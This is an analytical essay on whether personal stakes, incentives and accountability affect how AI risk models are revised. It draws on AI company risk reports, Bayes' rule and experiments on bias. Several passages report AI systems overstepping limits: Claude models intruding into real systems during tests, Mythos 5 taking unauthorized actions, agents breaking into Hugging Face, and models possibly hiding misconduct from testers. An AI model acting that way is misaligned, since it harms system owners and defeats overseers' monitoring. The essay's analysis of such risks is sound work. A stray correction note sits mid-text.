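# How incentives and stakes affect whether AI risk models are revised in response to evidence

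## Risk models, stakes and what counts as revising a model

A risk model is an account of how a harm could occur, with an estimate of its likelihood and severity. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked with such models. In AI, the people who hold them range from companies that build the systems to writers who argue about systems nobody has built yet, and they differ in what they stand to lose. A developer with a bad model risks financial losses, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, while a theorist mostly risks embarrassment. If the harm occurs, much of it would fall on members of the public who had no risk model.

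To find out whether those differences affect how readily people change their minds in response to tests and incidents, we have to know what counts as a change of mind. This isn't obvious, because a company can alter a published risk rating without believing anything new, and can also carry on as before after its beliefs have changed.

### The parts of a risk model

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A risk model therefore has four parts: hazard, path to harm, probability and severity. Touzet and colleagues trace this scheme to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario, its likelihood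 and its consequences.

With AI, the hazard is usually something a system can do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks each risk into hazard, event and consequence, and classes capabilities as hazards because the same capability can serve good or bad ends. Touzet and colleagues argue that a test score is only an input to a risk estimate. Even if a system answers virology questions very well, estimating the probability of an epidemic also requires knowing who would be asking and what other obstacles they would face.

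The fullest risk models that AI companies publish are in their risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophe and describes for each the threat, the role of AI, the potential magnitude and the likelihood. In its model for known biological weapons, the hazard is the knowledge of biology in Anthropic's Claude models. The path to harm is that a person without expertise finds a "universal jailbreak" (a trick that defeats the system's refusals across a whole subject) and then asks dozens of questions over weeks or months. The severity is that of a pandemic. Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". It had no confident view on whether one long session might be enough, and said it would trust its safeguards less if so.

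A safety framework is a company's published rules on what it will do when dangerous capabilities appear. Each capability threshold in it is a condensed risk model that triggers action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that reserves "High" for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and "Critical" for those that open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The developer tracks a capability only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. All four parts of a risk model are therefore there in some form, though the probability is only implicit in the judgement that danger begins at about this level. The evaluation gave the framework 9% for risk modelling methodology, criticising the developer for publishing very little on how it arrived at probability and severity, and for modelling risks only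 after deciding what to track.

A theorist's probability of catastrophe, informally called "p(doom)", is often calculated by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditional steps. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a theorist gives an 80% chance that someone builds AI systems far more capable than people. If so, she gives a 50% chance that some of these systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, then 40% that those systems gain more power than people can take back, and then 50% that the loss is permanent. The product is 8%. The severity is defined as close to the maximum, so nearly all the argument is about the path and the probabilities, and none of the four numbers is based on a record of past cases.

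Company reports have more of this problem than their format suggests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" and says that where historical data are sparse or absent, analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, whose limits in this field remain underexplored. Anthropic's February ratings are given in words, without percentages, and the company describes its model for novel biological weapons as inherently uncertain.

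### Four things that evidence can change

People may respond to evidence by changing the estimate, the structure of the model, the decision rule (what they have said they will do at a given level of risk) or their behaviour. Only the estimate and the structure are part of the risk model. A change in the decision rule or in behaviour may follow from a revision of the model, or it may have another cause.

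In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", but its behaviour mostly stayed the same. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and was not slowing development broadly. The February rating centred on Claude Opus 4.6, while the one in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) centred on two newer systems, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. A rating of current products could therefore rise because the products changed, even if nobody's beliefs about AI did. A theorist's probability for one fixed event does not have this ambiguity, because the event being assessed stays the same.

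The structure of the argument also changed between those two editions. In February Anthropic rested its case on four claims about how Claude had behaved and what it could hide. By August it had eight claims, which sort misalignment by whether the company already knows of it and whether it appears everywhere or only in particular contexts. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new argument still came out at "very low". Anthropic then raised the published rating to "low" to allow for added uncertainty.

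Changing a risk model's structure, for example by leaving out a class of accidents, can also lower the total risk estimate without anyone having become more optimistic. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the causes of harm. The August version excludes them, and thezvi objects that most of the trouble in a recent case at OpenAI, where the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, was incidental harm of this sort.

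A company can also change its decision rules without changing its estimate of the risk. Also in August, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons, which according to thezvi now depends only on whether a system can substitute for scarce human expertise. That edit implies nothing about the likelihood of an attack. The same is true of the company's rewrite of its whole scaling policy earlier in the year. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi said the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. That is a serious charge, but it concerns what Anthropic will do about a risk, not how large the company thinks the risk is. When a company rewords a threshold, though, it may have changed either its rule or its view of where danger begins, and the text alone rarely shows which.

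Finally, a company can strengthen its protections before test results reach the threshold it set. Anthropic had participants spend two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The internet group scored 25% on the graders' rubric and the Claude group 63%, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. This was below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 protections, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

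Some changes in a published rating fall into none of the four categories. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk given in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the document that accompanies the model's release, from "low" to "very low". The change made the summary match the body of the document, which had said "very low" all along. Someone who counted revisions by comparing summaries would have mistaken this typing correction for a lower estimate of risk.

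### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence warrants. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the risk model is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is wrong. If someone gives a risk model a 10% chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 9. If an incident then occurs that is six times as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong, the odds become 6 to 9, which is 6 chances in 15, or 40%.

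Now suppose the incident was equally likely either way. The ratio is then 1, and the estimate should stay at 10%, however frightening or widely reported the incident was. A person who reads about an AI accident and does not change their estimate may therefore be stubborn or may be right. To tell which, one has to compare how likely the accident was under their model and under its rival.

The same rule applies to periods without incidents. Suppose the incident had a 60% chance of happening in a given year if the model is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong (the same ratio of six). A year without the incident then has a 40% chance if the model is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong, so the probability that the model is right falls from 10% to about 4.7%. Before the year began, there was a 15% chance of an incident, which would raise that probability to 40%, and an 85% chance of none, which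 would lower it to 4.7%. The average weighted by those chances is again 10%. Someone whose estimate jumps after every incident and never falls in between is making an arithmetical mistake, and so is someone who explains every incident away.

Real incidents are harder to score, mostly because the ratio depends on the question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If the question is whether Claude will attack real targets for ends of its own, the ratio is close to 1 unless the transcripts distinguish between two explanations, since a system with such ends might have broken in, but so might one that took the instructions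 at face value and did the exercise.

The same four cases are strong evidence that a developer might not notice its tests leaking onto the internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the intrusions, which happened in January and came to light in August. thezvi raised this point against the company's assurance that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving system. An accidental connection cannot explain Claude's conduct in another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that it still took unauthorized actions.

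Treating related incidents as independent can also distort a risk estimate. If one incident multiplies the odds by six, four independent incidents would multiply them by six four times, raising a probability of 10% to above 99%. But all four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and this common cause makes them much weaker evidence than four independent incidents. I would guess that overreaction usually comes from this kind of counting, and underreaction from giving clean tests too much weight.

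[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted.]

Clean test results need the same scrutiny. If dangerous systems could hide misconduct from their testers, they would pass about as often as safe ones, and a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. This is why Anthropic's August argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the company accepts that many of its other claims fail if this one is false.

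### Who stands to lose what

A stake is whatever a person gains or loses depending on what happens. Four kinds matter here, and they fall on different people.

| Stake | What someone can lose | Who in AI bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Revenue, investment, the value of shares | Developers, their investors and staff who hold equity; insurers that cover AI losses |
| Legal exposure | Damages, fines, court orders | Developers and the firms that deploy their systems |
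| Reputation | Credibility, influence, future work | Anyone who publishes an estimate; for most theorists, nearly all they have at risk |
| Physical exposure | Life, health, the systems people depend on | The public, which includes the people who build and study AI |

The sums on the developers' side are very large. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories. (Their newsletter belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, so it is a party to that quarrel.)

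What triggers a loss matters more than the size of the stake. A member of the public loses if the harm happens. A company about to sell shares can lose as soon as it publishes a higher risk estimate, even if no harm follows. It can also lose later, perhaps more heavily, if it publishes a low estimate and the harm happens. A theorist known for a prediction can lose standing by being wrong or by retracting it.

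Physical exposure is also not always equal. An AI company's chief executive has as much to lose as anyone in a catastrophe that spares nobody, but the losses from smaller accidents tend to fall on people outside the company. For example, the owners of the systems that Claude broke into had no part in the tests.

### Practitioners and theorists

Practitioners build, test, secure, deploy or insure AI systems, so they see outcomes in their daily work. Theorists do not run present systems, and their risk models rest mainly on arguments about future ones. These roles are two ends of a range, and a person's position on it can change.

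Evan Hubinger co-wrote an influential theoretical account in 2019 of how a trained system might come to pursue hidden goals. Six years later he was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the sabotage risk from the company's deployed models. Joe Benton moved in the opposite direction, leaving Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to warn the public from outside (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse*, 2026). Leaving changed his stakes and ended his daily contact with the systems, though he presumably kept what he had learned from them.

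A person's place on the range also depends on the question. An engineer at an AI company who estimates how often users get past a safety filter can check the estimate against logs within days. The same engineer has no logs to check when estimating the chance that a future system seizes control of a government, and is then doing a theorist's work despite being employed by a company.

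## How personal stakes can sharpen or bias judgement

An engineer with logs to check can find out within days that an estimate was wrong, if she wants to. She has a reason to examine the evidence closely if a mistake would hurt her, but a reason to look for favourable evidence if one answer would benefit her more than another. Most real stakes have some of both effects, so people can reasonably argue either that personal stakes make risk models better or that they make them worse.

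### The case for exposure

Taleb and Sandis (2013) make the best-known argument that risk-takers should share the harm they may cause, in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. They begin by claiming that in some fields a few extreme events (the "tail" of the distribution) account for most of the total gain or loss. A long run of ordinary years is then very little evidence about the danger, and nobody can wait long enough to collect the data needed to assess it.

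The next premise is that the person creating a risk knows things about it that an inspector may not. A builder knows where he cut corners on a house, and the foundation is where an inspector is least likely to notice. Even people who can't estimate the chance of a disaster usually know which disasters would harm other people rather than themselves.

Then comes pay. Suppose a fund manager takes a share of every gain, returns nothing after a loss, and keeps the job until the first big loss. Taleb and Sandis derive his expected total pay, which over many periods is roughly

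share × average gain × F / (1 − F)

where F is the probability of getting through one period without the big loss. The size of the loss doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. To see what that does, take some invented figures: a manager who keeps 20% of a gain of 1 in each good year. If he runs a 10% yearly chance of losing 9, his clients break even on average and he can expect 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 over his career. If he switches to a 1% yearly chance of losing 200, his clients lose about 1 a year on average and he can expect 0.2 × 99 = 19.8. He is eleven times better off for having made the disaster rarer and far worse.

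Taleb and Sandis conclude that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. They call this rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They admire the law of Hammurabi, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, though they accept that a financial penalty can replace execution.

Very little of Taleb and Sandis's argument for exposing people to the risks they create is about improving judgement. A manager who knows he is hiding a risk needs a reason to stop, not a more accurate model of the risk. The other half of the argument is about removal. A reckless driver eventually crashes and leaves the road, and an unskilled forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt. Taleb and Sandis expect exposure to deal quickly with people who hide risks, but to force out people who fool themselves only slowly. Removal doesn't require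 anyone to learn, so an industry could end up with better risk models because the people with bad ones had left, without anyone having revised a model.

Removal also works worst where the first premise says it matters most. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, about 90% of the people running the risk will get through a decade unharmed, and they will look like good judges. A catastrophe that spares nobody would remove the careful along with the careless. Taleb and Sandis concede a further problem in a footnote. Overconfident chief executives sometimes put a great deal of their own wealth into their companies, and "end up taking more risk because they have skin in the game". (They add that such executives at least run a higher risk of ruining themselves, which is the removal argument again.)

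Taleb and Sandis complain that forecasters can be right more often than wrong by betting on likely events and ignoring unlikely ones, however large. This applies well to AI, where a pundit who announces every January that AI will cause no catastrophe that year will be right every year until one happens. Taleb and Sandis count reputation as skin in the game, but only where others can trace the harm back to the person who caused it. Otherwise, they advise listeners to ignore forecasters' predictions and look at what the forecasters own.

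### What higher pay does to judgement

Many people take the skin-in-the-game argument further and conclude that a person with something to lose will think more clearly. Psychologists and economists have tested this for decades by paying people for correct answers.

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people who received no, low or high pay for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped where the main obstacle was inattention. In one experiment, people who earned 10 cents an item recalled 12.0 of 28 accounting controls, against 9.8 for people on a flat fee. Pay lowered performance in a few tasks. In another experiment, researchers gave people a simple formula for predicting which students had won honours and told them it was right 70% of the time. People without an incentive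 mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned money for each correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right.

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results with what they call cognitive capital, meaning the skills and methods a person brings to a task. Effort improves an answer only if the person has the right method. Experience can therefore improve performance as much as higher pay, and they cite an estimate from auction experiments that one session of practice had about the same effect as multiplying the pay by ten. They acknowledge that their review was informal and its sample wasn't random. Still, they found no replicated study in which, in their judgement, higher pay alone had made irrational behaviour disappear.

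Most of those studies used small sums, so people might still get it right if the stakes were much larger. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this possibility in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could fund very high stakes. They offered some students a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. Everyone first answered questions without a bonus. The tasks covered four familiar errors, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate) and neglect of base rates.

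The large bonus made people try harder, and they spent 39% longer on each question than those with the small bonus, but their answers barely improved. On trick questions where a tempting answer comes to mind first, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. On the other tasks Enke and colleagues found no statistically reliable gain, and even with a month's income at stake the error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. They had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results, and on average these forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% between the small and very large bonuses.

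The base-rate questions are the closest to revising a risk model, because they require Bayes' rule. In one, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, because there are so many more healthy women that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. In the version without a diagram, and in a similar problem about car accidents, about 11% of answers were close to the right figure with the small bonus and about 8% with the large one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people's answers were too high. If people reason this way about an AI incident, raising their stakes will probably make them spend longer on the problem without correcting the mistake.

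These experiments lasted about an hour, however, and participants could not consult a statistician. A company with billions at risk can hire people who know Bayes' rule. Camerer and Hogarth think that incentives surely matter for building skill over years, which no laboratory session can show. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that having a stake immediately improves judgement, but they provide little evidence about how it affects an organisation over a decade.

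They also paid only for accuracy. An employee at an AI company rarely has a stake like that.

### When one answer pays better

Researchers study the other kind of stake by giving people a side and then paying them to be accurate. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a road accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded based on it, with a reward for guessing close to the actual award. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes.

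In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants' guesses, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The judge had awarded $30,560. The experimenters asked the other pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. Among these pairs, the average gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had told people about the bias, but this had no effect. Those people expected their opponent to be biased and thought they themselves were immune.

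In a related experiment, the bias was larger when people learned their role before reading the evidence than when they learned it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. On this account, a student who reads the file as a plaintiff gives more weight to whatever helps the plaintiff, then makes an honest estimate from what she has taken in.

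Business students in a mock lawsuit may not resemble professionals with reputations to protect. Studying real lawyers raises a different problem, because they choose their cases and may take the ones they already believe in. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where people who are good at arguing are assigned sides at random. Debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and then, just before speaking, estimated the probability that factual claims related to the motion were true. They could win money for accurate answers.

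After those 15 minutes, debaters on opposite sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought the convenient facts were. They also differed by 5.9 points on the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win in other rooms, where their own skill had no effect. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap on facts had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap on winning had widened to about 8, but neither change was large enough to show that debating reduced or increased the bias. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts, but not about their side's chances.

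Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that their effects are about 21% of the average in earlier laboratory experiments. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated one of the lawsuit experiments and found largely similar results, though Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the average effect was half as large. A gap of 7 points after fifteen minutes is still large, given that the debaters would probably argue the opposite side of something else that afternoon. Someone who has argued one side of the AI debate for ten years has had more time to collect reasons, though no experiment shows how much the effect grows over that time.

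### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model helps to show which stakes push which way. It is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Suppose a person's evidence supports a risk of p, but she can hold a lower belief q. Believing the risk lower brings her a benefit of b for each unit of difference. Being wrong costs her something too, and the cost grows with the square of the error, so small errors are cheap and large ones expensive. Her net gain is

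b(p − q) − (c/2)(p − q)²

Suppose someone takes comfort in believing that a risk is low. Her evidence supports a probability p, but she believes a lower probability q. Lowering q further adds comfort at a rate b and losses from misjudging the risk at a rate c(p − q). She gains by lowering it until the two rates are equal, which happens when p − q = b/c. If b = 0.02 and c = 0.2, the distortion is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, so she believes the risk is 15% when her evidence supports 25%.

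Equity makes it more rewarding to believe a company will do well, because the holder can enjoy the prospect of wealth only while she believes it. A career also rewards favourable beliefs, since an employee who sincerely thinks the product is safe avoids a quarrel with her manager and makes a better case to customers and regulators. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side got higher scores. Personal exposure makes a mistaken belief more harmful to the person who holds it when her own decisions determine whether she gets hurt, as with a test pilot who inspects the aircraft. Legal liability can also make mistaken beliefs more harmful to their holder.

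The condition about her own decisions matters a great deal. If she is one of a hundred people with an equal say in whether to release a system, she has only about a hundredth of the influence, so she loses about a hundredth as much by being wrong. With c at 0.002, b/c is 10, but a probability can't move by more than 1. Under a literal reading of the model, she would believe the risk was zero. Real people would stop short of that because they need some plausible reason for what they believe, rather than because they fear being wrong. This is why c can be tiny for nearly everyone even when everyone's life is threatened. A member of the public may have her life at stake in AI risk and still lose nothing by getting the probability wrong, because her opinion doesn't affect what the companies build.

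Personal exposure to a risk can even increase b, the benefit a person gets from a lower estimate of it. If a disaster would kill her, believing in it is frightening, and relief from that fear is part of b.

In the model, a biased person is always too optimistic, but she usually revises her belief by the full amount. The distortion b/c doesn't depend on p, so when evidence raises p from 25% to 40%, her belief rises from 15% to 30%. Near zero, however, she may not revise at all. If evidence raises p from 2% to 9%, her belief stays at zero even though the risk has more than quadrupled. Estimates of AI catastrophe often lie in this low range. Above it, stakes reduce revision only if they change along with the evidence, for instance when bad news arrives just before a company sells shares and b jumps.

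There is some evidence that the model does not describe how minds work. Schwardmann and colleagues offered some debaters a prize of €5 for accuracy and others €50. If the prize were the whole of c, the larger prize should have cut the distortion to a tenth. They found no sign that it reduced the bias about facts, and the reduction they found in the bias about winning could have been chance. But the test was weaker than the tenfold difference in prizes suggests, because their scoring rule also penalised the square of the error. If each side had moved about 3.6 points from its honest belief, a debater would have lost around 6 cents in expected winnings with the large prize and less than a cent with the small one. People may not respond to costs that small. Or they may not choose their distortions and simply think of more arguments for their own side, in which case writing down the weaknesses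 of their case should help more than a bigger prize.

### How denial spreads through an organisation

One employee's bias might not matter if her colleagues corrected it. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou worked out when they would reinforce it instead. In his model, everyone in an organisation sees the same bad news about a shared project. Expecting a bad outcome is painful, so accepting the news hurts, and each person can either accept it or explain it away. Each person's future also depends on what the others do.

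Suppose her colleagues ignore the news and keep putting money into a failing project, making her own prospects worse every month. The truth is then more painful than it would be among realists, which gives her more reason to deny it too. In the notation above, other people's denial raises her b. Bénabou concludes that denial is contagious when it harms others in this way. If her colleagues' optimism instead does her good, perhaps because they work harder on something that will benefit her even if the news is bad, the truth is easier to bear and she has less reason to avoid it. Bénabou finds that denial limits itself in such cases.

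Two organisations with identical stakes can settle into opposite habits, one acknowledging bad news and the other explaining it away, because each habit sustains itself. In a hierarchy, the leaders' attitude spreads downwards because their decisions most affect everyone else's prospects. The model also explains why an organisation may sincerely want dissenters in advance but resent them once they speak.

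This is theory, and Bénabou didn't measure denial in any AI company. But the condition under which denial spreads looks plausible there. If an engineer believes that her employer and its rivals will continue whatever she thinks, she can do nothing with a high estimate of the danger except worry. Being able to leave weakens this mechanism, but less so if the danger would reach her wherever she went.

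### Bankers and their own houses

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied bankers who packaged home loans into securities that later collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. They wanted to know whether the bankers had hidden a risk they understood or failed to see it. Bankers who knew that house prices were about to fall would probably have been careful with their own houses, whatever they told their clients. The researchers therefore looked up the bankers' own home purchases and sales, the sort of check that Taleb and Sandis recommend.

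"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" uses public records to trace the home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level managers who worked on mortgage-backed securities. It compares them with stock analysts who didn't follow housebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. A manager who foresaw the crash might have sold a house in 2004–2006 and rented, while one who was merely uneasy might have put off buying a second home or moving to a bigger one. On average the securitisation managers did neither, and some groups of them were especially aggressive in adding to their housing.

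The people packaging home loans put their own money into the same housing market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew of the danger and kept quiet. Their personal stake didn't make them see the danger, but that doesn't show that their bonuses had biased them. They may have made the same honest mistake as many other people. Their purchases are also imperfect evidence of what they believed, since someone might buy a house to live in even at a price she thinks too high. The study is stronger evidence that they held a mistaken belief than of why they held it. How banks' formal risk models responded to losses is a separate question.

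Catching people who lie about AI risk would therefore not be enough. Penalties for concealment work on people who know the risk, but someone who sincerely believes a low estimate has nothing to conceal and can pass any test of honesty.

### Equity, careers and warnings in AI

Nobody appears to have run a comparable study on the staff of AI companies. Many of them hold much of their wealth in their employer's equity, however, and at least one company has used that equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said that it would not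 take back vested equity and released former employees from the promise.

Those terms give employees a reason to stay quiet. An engineer who privately thinks the risk is 20% and says nothing has no bias in her risk model, although a survey of public statements would count her among the optimists. But silence may eventually distort beliefs too. If employees with worrying evidence don't share it, their colleagues estimate the risk from a sample that leaves out the bad news, and can end up too optimistic even when their reasoning is sound.

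People who think AI is extremely dangerous often won't take a job building it, so a company's staff would be less worried than outsiders even if owning shares had no effect on anyone's views. Isolating the effect of equity would require following the same people as their holdings changed, or finding something like the debaters' random assignment. Share sales by executives would be a poor substitute for house purchases, because an executive may sell only to diversify, and a company can do very well while putting other people at risk.

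The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI for a living. A researcher at a charity founded to reduce the risk of catastrophe would have trouble telling donors that she now thinks the risk is negligible. Much of the philanthropic money in this field has come from a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so a grantee who lost that funder's confidence would have few other funders of similar size to approach. An author known for a high p(doom) depends on it for readers and invitations. In the model, b changes sign for these people, and their estimate of the risk ends up higher than the evidence supports.

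People who warn about AI risk have far less money at stake than a founder with shares, but the distortion depends on the ratio of what someone gains from a belief (b) to what they lose if it is wrong (c), and c may be tiny for them too. Someone whose warning proves exaggerated may lose some standing, or may avoid even that by saying that the danger is still to come or that the warning helped to prevent it. Giving up a fortune to speak out is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere belief can still be biased. The debaters were mostly sincere after fifteen minutes with a randomly assigned side.

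## How accountability affects the updating of beliefs

Telling students in the mock lawsuit about their bias didn't reduce it, and a bigger prize did little to reduce the debaters' bias. Another approach is accountability, which means that people expect to have to explain their judgements to someone else. People often demand more accountability after a risk assessment turns out to be wrong.

### When having to explain oneself helps

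In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability helps most when people learn, before committing to a position, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, and those who have already taken a position concentrate on defending it.

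All three reactions appeared in an earlier experiment. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with a stranger. The experimenters told some of this second group that the stranger was liberal, told others that he was conservative, and told the rest nothing about his views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half stated their position first.

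Coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Seeing only one side of an issue scored 1, and working out when each side had the better case might score 5. Among people who wrote their thoughts before stating a position, the average was 1.56 for the anonymous group and 2.05 for those who expected to talk with a stranger whose views they didn't know. Among people who stated a position first, expecting the same conversation lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. They had known about the conversation from the start, so an early warning doesn't help much if people go on record before they think about the issue.

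People who wrote first also moved towards a stranger whose views they knew. On a seven-point scale of liberal attitudes, they averaged 4.80 when anonymous, 5.49 when expecting a liberal and 4.37 when expecting a conservative. Their private notes shifted in the same direction, so they were probably doing more than telling the stranger what he wanted to hear. (The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and a more complicated opinion about capital punishment isn't necessarily a better one.)

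Studies that measured how accountability affects accuracy have mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously. In others, accountable people put more money into failing projects or let barely relevant information distract them. Similarly, a risk assessor who wants to look thorough may give weight to an incident that was equally likely whether or not her model is right.

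*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies judged 12 ads, received consumer research, and then predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Research and account staff who expected to justify their predictions gave the consumer research more weight than colleagues who did not, while creative staff who expected to justify theirs gave it less. Each group leaned towards the kind of reasoning that its superiors and colleagues respected.

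Accountability made these people read the research more carefully, and they relied more on their own judgement when the research was a poor guide. It also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. If an AI company's safety team answers to other safety researchers and its product team answers to customers, asking both to justify a risk estimate could widen the gap between their estimates.

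### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means judging a doctor on whether she ordered the right tests, while outcome accountability means judging her on whether the patient recovered. She can be punished for bad luck if she is judged by the outcome, but rewarded for following a bad procedure if she is judged by the process.

Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). It tends to make people search for information more thoroughly and give better-calibrated probabilities. The advantage depends on the task. The three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement when each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, but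 not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. People can solve the first kind of task by working out a rule for each clue. For the second kind, they have to compare the whole case with cases they remember, and having to justify their method didn't help with that.

With many AI risks, the effect of one factor depends on another. A system's knowledge of virology may add little danger if no malicious user can reach it, but a great deal if a jailbreak is circulating. An assessor who scores knowledge and access separately and adds the scores can easily defend the method, but it may give the wrong answer.

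Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organisations. Experimenters usually don't tell participants what counts as a good method, so participants have to think broadly enough to satisfy almost anyone. But an employee usually knows the approved procedure and can protect herself by following it, even if it is defective. The experiments may also have treated people accountable for their process differently from people accountable for outcomes, beyond the type of accountability itself. The first group often expected an interview about their reasoning, which signals respect, while the second sometimes just got a bonus for being right.

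Patil and colleagues see outcome accountability as a way to get people to look beyond inadequate rules. This helps only if people can find something better. In what appears to be one of their examples, the honours-prediction experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review, people paid for accuracy tended to drop the formula and did worse.

People can also game either system. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods. A team of forecasters could similarly improve its average score by choosing more easy questions. Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which colleagues approve each other's paperwork.

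### A score that rewards honesty

Judging forecasters by results requires a score, and a badly chosen score gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes an accident has a 30% chance of happening but is tempted to say 10%, perhaps to please her employer. If she says 30%, her expected score is

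0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If she says 10%, it is

0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.243 + 0.007 = 0.25

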